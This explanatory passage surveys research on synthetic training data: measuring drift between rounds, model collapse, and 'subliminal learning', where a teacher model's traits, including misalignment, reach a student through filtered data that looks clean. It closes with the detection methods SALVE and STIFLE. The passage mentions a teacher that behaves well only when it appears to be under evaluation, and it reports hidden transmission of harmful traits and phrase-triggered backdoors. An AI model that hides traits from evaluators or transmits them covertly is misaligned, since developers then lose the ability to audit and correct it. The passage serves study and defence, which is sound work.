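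The easiest check is to count the words, list items and four-word sequences in each round, then rank the sequences by how much their rates changed between rounds. In a large corpus, even trivial changes are statistically significant, so the size of a change is more useful than a significance test.

Phrase counts can miss a habit that takes several forms. For their SimpleStories dataset, Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini start each story with a prescribed letter and part of speech. This removed the dominant opening, and the most common phrase, "took a deep breath", appeared in only 7.5% of stories. But "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of", "felt the weight of" and "felt a sense of" each appeared in 2 to 4%, and all four reflect one way of describing emotion. Counting sequences of parts of speech can catch some of these habits. All TinyStories texts contained at least one of that dataset's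 hundred most common six-word part-of-speech patterns, compared with 88.9% for SimpleStories.

A classifier trained to separate two rounds can find differences that nobody thought to count. Let *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) be the probabilities of text *y* in the two rounds, with equally many texts from each. The best possible classifier always picks the round in which the text is more likely, so its accuracy is

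$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \max\big(p(y),q(y)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathrm{TV}\big), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two rounds is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. No classifier can be more accurate than the best possible one, so an accuracy of *a* on new texts means that TV is at least 2*a* − 1. At 60% accuracy, TV is at least 0.2.

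Low accuracy doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the classifier may be weak. On texts from models without post-training, Sun and colleagues' accuracy ranged from 66.0% to 87.3% depending on the language model behind the classifier. Some changes also leave little trace in single texts. When all the texts came from one Llama model at five different temperatures, the classifier identified the temperature only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. High accuracy may reflect a change of subject rather than style. Repeating the test on shuffled, unformatted or paraphrased texts, as Sun and colleagues did, helps narrow down what changed. Texts from the same seed should all go into either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may learn to recognize the seed.

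Embeddings show whether the meaning of the texts has shifted. *Break Step* (2026), which trains models repeatedly on their own text, measures how far the average embedding has moved from generation 0. The average can stay in place while the corpus narrows around it, so *Break Step* also tracks how much wording the texts share and how well an old model, GPT-2-large, predicts them. A new stock opening that barely affects the meaning may not show up in the embeddings.

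All of these checks need a fixed baseline. A developer can set aside some instructions with their original answers, have every new version of the model answer the same instructions, and keep the embedding model and any judge unchanged. Comparing each round only with the previous one can hide slow drift. If answers grow by 2% per round, each increase looks small, but after 20 rounds the answers are 49% longer. The set of instructions should include rare subjects, because it can't reveal drift on subjects it leaves out. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that repeated training cuts off the rare end of a distribution instead of weakening everything equally, which an average can conceal.

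### When drift is intended

Some drift is intended. Evol-Instruct should make instructions longer, and a student trained on a more careful teacher's outputs should hedge more. Writing down the expected changes before the run makes unexpected ones easier to spot, but an expected change can still go too far.

A developer can test whether an added condition in an instruction matters by deleting it and checking whether the correct answer changes. A budget limit on a travel plan changes which plans are acceptable, but the rule that Nedy must eat crackers while standing on one foot only adds length, because it doesn't change how many crackers Nedy eats. To test answers, the developer can have a model shorten them or remove their formatting without changing the content, then train one student on the original answers and another on the edited ones. If both students do equally well on tests where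 style doesn't affect the score, the extra length or formatting was unnecessary.

LLM judges are a poor choice for this decision unless the developer corrects for their biases. Song reviews evidence that they favor longer answers and texts from their own model family. These biases can add to the drift if the judges filter every round. Song describes adjusting scores for length and using a judge from another family as partial remedies.

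### Training over many generations

If each model trains on the previous one's output, small shifts can accumulate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The model loses rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

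Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a corpus has *M* items and a certain kind of item appears with probability 1/*M*. The chance that the next corpus contains none is (1 − 1/*M*)ᴹ, or about 37%. A model that learns only from that corpus then never produces that kind of item again, so losses are permanent and add up over generations.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then training each later generation on text generated by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when later generations had no original data. When every generation kept a random 10% of the original data, the model got only slightly worse.

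Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data. Test loss rose with each generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so keeping the original corpus helped even though it was synthetic.

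They also proved a limit for a simple linear model in which every generation adds some noise. If new data replaces old data, the noise adds up in full. If the data accumulates, the noise from generation *i* is only one part in *i* of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The totals after *n* generations are proportional to

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 = n}_{\text{replace}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64}_{\text{accumulate}}$$

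After 100 generations, the error is 100 units in the first case and 1.63 in the second. A larger corpus alone is not enough to limit the error. If generation *i* trains on *i* times as much data, all of it from the latest model, it still adds 1/*i* units of error, and the total keeps growing (5.19 after 100 generations).

Even with accumulation, the error still rose slowly in an experiment with pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images.

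*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the reply, because it proves that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Much of the conflict is about how to define collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any loss of performance compared with real data as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. A model that gets somewhat worse and then stabilizes has collapsed only under the first kind. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same graph of an image generator's error, which doubled and then levelled off.

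Schaeffer and colleagues consider runaway failure unlikely when data accumulates, but they expect some rare content to disappear. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so they are not neutral in this dispute. They calculate that the larger a dataset is, the longer repeated resampling takes to reduce it to one kind of item. For web-scale data, that would take trillions of models. Rare items can vanish much sooner, as the 37% figure shows.

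By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about how serious the problem is. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally irreversible and warn that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it, though they list keeping real data among the remedies. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points out that earlier proofs of stability typically assume simple models and a growing supply of real data. In *Break Step*, small models trained on their own text all lost variety in their wording, but some much faster than others.

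These experiments are a poor guide to a single round of fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's answers, because nothing feeds back into the teacher. They matter more for self-play and for pipelines that reuse their own output as examples. Keeping the original seeds and answers in every round is easy, and both sides of the dispute agree that it helps.

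## Can data that passes inspection still pass on the teacher's traits?

A program can detect stock phrases or frequent lists by counting words. But a teacher can also pass on traits with no visible connection to the text it writes, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a teacher that only continued lists of numbers.

### Owls in number sequences

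The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to love owls. It continued sequences such as "285, 574, 384", and a program discarded every answer that didn't match a strict number format. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked the copy about its favorite animal in many different ways.

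The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The control students had also trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, so neither the format nor fine-tuning alone explains the difference.

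Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still became misaligned. Students also became misaligned when trained on the teacher's step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, even though a filter kept only those with correct answers and harmless reasoning. These solutions would have passed a check for correct labels. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

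Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading many examples, prompting language models to classify them, and putting examples into a model's context, but none of these methods reliably found the traits. The effect also depended on whether teacher and student started from the same base model, which is better evidence against hidden references. If the numbers hinted at owls, any capable student should be able to detect the hint, but numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not transmit the preference to a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the *Nature* version, gives the condition as the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

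### A step from a common starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, provided both started from the same weights. A simplified version with squared error shows why. Let δ be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for whatever inputs the corpus contains. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about *J*δ. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one step of size η to reduce this difference changes its weights by

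$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta J^\top J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product on the right measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. It is a square, so it can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives and a different gap to close, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

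In a test on a small image classifier, a student trained on a teacher's outputs learned to recognize handwritten digits, even though its training data included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

The theorem doesn't predict how much of a trait a student will acquire. It covers a single training step, while real students take thousands of steps and are trained on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full outputs. It also assumes the teacher's weights have changed. The owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

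### Faithful paraphrases

Lists of numbers are far from ordinary instruction data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) came closer by having the teacher paraphrase English sentences, so only the wording could vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, was prompted to love a particular animal and paraphrased each sentence about 15 times.

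A judge model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and a program kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. Each animal had a list of banned words, which for dolphins included "ocean" and "swim", and the program also dropped any text containing one. A second judge rescored samples from the dolphin and eagle data and rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Gisler and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases for each animal, and a control student on 10,000 from a teacher with no system prompt.

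They repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with sentences that disparaged the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the students named the animal as their favorite than the control students did.

| Teacher's favorite | Unrelated sentences | Disparaging sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
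| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

A student trained on thousands of insults to dolphins came to prefer dolphins when a dolphin-loving teacher had worded the insults. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because after training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults, the student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could be chance.

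Some paraphrases may still have conveyed the trait through their meaning. One sentence argued for taking money away from dolphin conservation, and the teacher turned it into an argument for "redirecting funds towards dolphins". Gisler and colleagues found seven such reversals or softenings among the dolphin paraphrases that the second judge had flagged, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases in that sample. That seems too few to explain an 18-point rise, but no human raters assessed the fidelity of the whole corpus.

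The small effects are less certain than they look because the confidence intervals reflect variation among the 50 test questions, not among repeated runs of the experiment. In related experiments with open models, described below, results varied considerably with the random seed used to generate the data. The dolphin and eagle effects are large enough to take seriously, but the two-point gain for wolves might not appear in a second run.

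Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, found similar variation with news summaries, a common kind of instruction data. After training on filtered summaries from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a preference for whales, a copy of that model named whales nearly 100% of the time. The same procedure with giraffes had no effect.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

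Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complex it can be. Full fine-tuning can instead change every weight freely.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 examples per dataset. With a wolf-loving teacher, the student named wolves 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, although it was the strongest case in the paraphrase experiment with GPT-4.1 nano. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared for every animal.

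The result also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues tested rank-8 students with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". Students trained with that same prompt named wolves 97.9% of the time, compared with 18.8% for students trained with Qwen's default prompt. Switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and matching prompts.

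Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, disputes the part about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all ranks, but the best rate depends on the rank. Feng reproduced their rise and fall across ranks using that single rate, then found that models trained at low ranks also acquired the trait when each rank had its best rate. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning still didn't transfer the trait with 10,000 examples, but every LoRA rank did with 250,000, and full fine-tuning came close as the data grew toward a million examples.

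Longer training alone doesn't explain this, because 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800 different ones. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal to rare "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Adding new examples may work better than repeating old ones because it adds new divergence tokens.

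Other work supports Feng. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) observed the effect with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained a Qwen model that also handles images on 100,000 number sequences. On average, the teacher's preferred answer became about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and 31 times at rank 256. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) now tunes the learning rate separately for every rank and for full fine-tuning.

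The title's claim is too strong, because full fine-tuning raises the amount of data needed to produce the effect but doesn't prevent it. A million examples is no longer a large corpus, since Nvidia used more than seven million for Nemotron 3 Super. However, Nvidia's examples came from several teachers, while Feng's all came from one teacher with one artificial trait.

Feng's results do not contradict the dependence on prompts, because Feng did not vary the system prompt. Egan and colleagues similarly found that students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little of the trait until the test questions also asked for reasoning. This dependence gives developers little protection, because a deployed model normally receives the same chat template in every conversation, and Nief and colleagues found that the template's markers alone can trigger the trait.

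### A shift in the teacher's activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also covers teachers with unchanged weights. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in a fairly constant direction. Adding the same shift as a steering vector makes a model behave much as if it had read the prompt.

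The shift slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. A student can imitate those changes by learning a similar shift, and the shift then also affects what it says about animals. Blank and colleagues tested each step:

1. They averaged the difference in activations with and without the trait prompt to obtain the teacher's vector.
2. They removed this vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the trait.
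3. They added the vector to a model with no trait prompt. Its numbers did transmit the trait.
4. They measured the student's own shift after training and found that it pointed in nearly the same direction. Undoing it removed more than half of the trait.

This account helps explain why some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, those whose vector could change the model's stated favorite also tended to transfer (correlation 0.75), and the four whose vector had no effect did not transfer. It also explains why a shared base model matters, because a vector's side effects on numbers differ from model to model.

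Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect, even in Qwen. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning, but they used 10,000 examples, which Feng also found to be too few. Tang and colleagues confirmed that steerable traits transfer better in a small model, but the link disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference.

### Different base models

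Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting point. They used small models that had only been pretrained, including versions of Pythia, a family of research models, that differed in their initial weights or the order of their training data. They ran many training configurations and counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

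| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last row has 774 such students, while chance would rarely give more than 229. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language.

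Ordinary text may pass more of a teacher's traits to other models than numbers do. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about New York City, Catholicism and Stalin between model families. Gisler and colleagues object that the filtered text still contained associations with these subjects. If so, a careful reader or a better filter might catch some of them.

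Subliminal transfer is most likely when the teacher and student share a base model, as they do in many pipelines for instruction data. In the Magpie experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated training data for Llama-3-8B, and in self-play the student usually trains on its own output or that of a copy.

### What reading examples cannot find

Reading more items helps an auditor estimate the rate of wrong labels more precisely or find rare faults, but it doesn't help detect the teacher's traits, because every item can be faultless. A teacher that loves dolphins still writes good paraphrases. The signal is a slight change in how often it picks one acceptable word over another, so someone could read the whole corpus without finding an example to object to.

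A program can detect some of these changes. Tang and colleagues took number sequences from an unbiased model and replaced each number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the biased teacher began with it. In Pythia, these artificial sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal was in simple counts. In OLMo, they produced only 5 to 36%. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so the signal there must depend on order or context.

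However, counts alone would not identify the trait. Any change to the teacher's prompt alters its word frequencies, and no one could tell from a table of three-digit numbers that the teacher loves owls. In the paraphrase experiment, the dolphin-loving teacher used "your" 21 times and the neutral teacher used it twice, but with thousands of words to compare, a few differences of that size may well be due to chance.

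### Testing the teacher and the student

Developers can instead test the teacher before it generates data. This requires few resources and covers every corpus the teacher will produce, but it can only catch traits the developer thinks to test for. The test should use the same system prompt as the generation run, because a prompt alone can create the trait. Cloud and colleagues warn that a teacher may behave well only when it appears to be under evaluation.

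The strength of a trait in the teacher also does not reliably predict what the student will acquire. Tang and colleagues taught several teachers a preference for bears using documents that stated it either at the start or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those whose documents stated the preference at the start passed on much less of it.

A direct test of the student compares it with a control student trained on a neutral teacher's answers to the same instructions, with the same filters and settings. The 60% and 12% in the owl experiment come from this design. In an experiment, the neutral teacher is easy to make by deleting the prompt that gives the teacher its trait. A developer who suspects an unknown trait in a finished model can't do this and may have to use an earlier version of the teacher instead. Any difference between the students could then also come from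 the two versions' different skills.

The test must also cover traits other than the suspected one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colors. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer's probability rose more than that of the answer the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make the student's probability of answering "green" rise more than its probability of answering "emerald".

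Sampling a student's answers can miss a trait it already has. Suppose training makes an answer 30 times as likely, raising its chance from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,300. The answer would appear once or twice on average in 5,000 test answers, or never if a top-p cutoff removes it. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand training steps, although the probability of that answer was rising throughout. Developers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly for any answer they can name in advance.

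A small pilot run can give false reassurance for a similar reason. In Feng's experiments, models fully fine-tuned on 10,000 examples showed no sign of the trait, but models fine-tuned on much larger sets did acquire it. A developer who plans to train on a million examples would therefore learn little from finding no trait in a pilot run on 10,000 of them.

Once a teacher turns out to have a bad trait, records of where data came from show which corpora to distrust, though they can't be used to detect the trait itself. The *Nature* paper recommends examining the origins of models and data as well as behavior. A useful record would include the teacher's exact version, its base model, its system prompt and the filters. It should also cover any reuse of the data, since developers such as the makers of Motif 3 build on text generated by other companies.

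Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's removes the best-documented route for trait transfer. The student can still copy visible habits, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hidden transfer becomes weaker but isn't ruled out. The choice may also reduce performance somewhat, since the best teacher in Tian and colleagues' comparison shared its student's base model.

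### Detection methods from late 2026

Several new methods look for a trait without relying on a reader to spot it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the direction in which a corpus pushes a model during training correlates with the teacher's steering vector. A developer could use this to screen data, but would need candidate vectors to compare that direction with.

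*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that tries to recover the teacher's prompt from the corpus. It relies on the fact that the prompt that generated a corpus also predicts it best, because the average loss under any other prompt is higher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' predictions. SALVE freezes the model, puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and trains them to predict the corpus. It then turns the vectors into words by asking the model to repeat its system prompt. It builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

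SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number sequences generated by teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. It also recovered the trait from corpora that had barely changed the student. Two Llama students, for example, showed almost no effect under the usual training recipe, but acquired the trait once Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt. A corpus that seems harmless with one training recipe may therefore be harmful with another.

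Recovered prompts can also contain invented material, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one prompt recovered from data selected for flattery. Because SALVE produces a single prompt, it may capture only the most prominent feature of a corpus. In ordinary instruction data, that could be the subject or the format, and SALVE could miss a weaker trait.

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, examines students instead. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and a separate copy of the base model trains on each. The changes in weights due to skills should vary from task to task, while a trait the teacher has all the time should appear in every copy to about the same degree. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in weights and *S* the covariance of the changes across tasks, STIFLE computes the direction

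$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

When the directions are uncorrelated, this weights each by its mean divided by its variance. A skill with a mean change of 5 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 1.25. A trait with a mean change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so it dominates the result even though it changes the model's weights less on average.

Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, each time computing the direction from nine and applying it to the one left out. Removing the direction suppressed the animal preference with little loss of task performance. Amplifying it made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer could discover the trait without guessing it first.

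STIFLE always returns some direction, and a harmless habit that appears in every task, such as opening with "Certainly", could satisfy the same conditions as a dangerous trait. STIFLE could also miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase. Egan and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at rank 8, with the same trait prompt for every task. Like Hu and colleagues, they evaluated their method on traits they had planted themselves.
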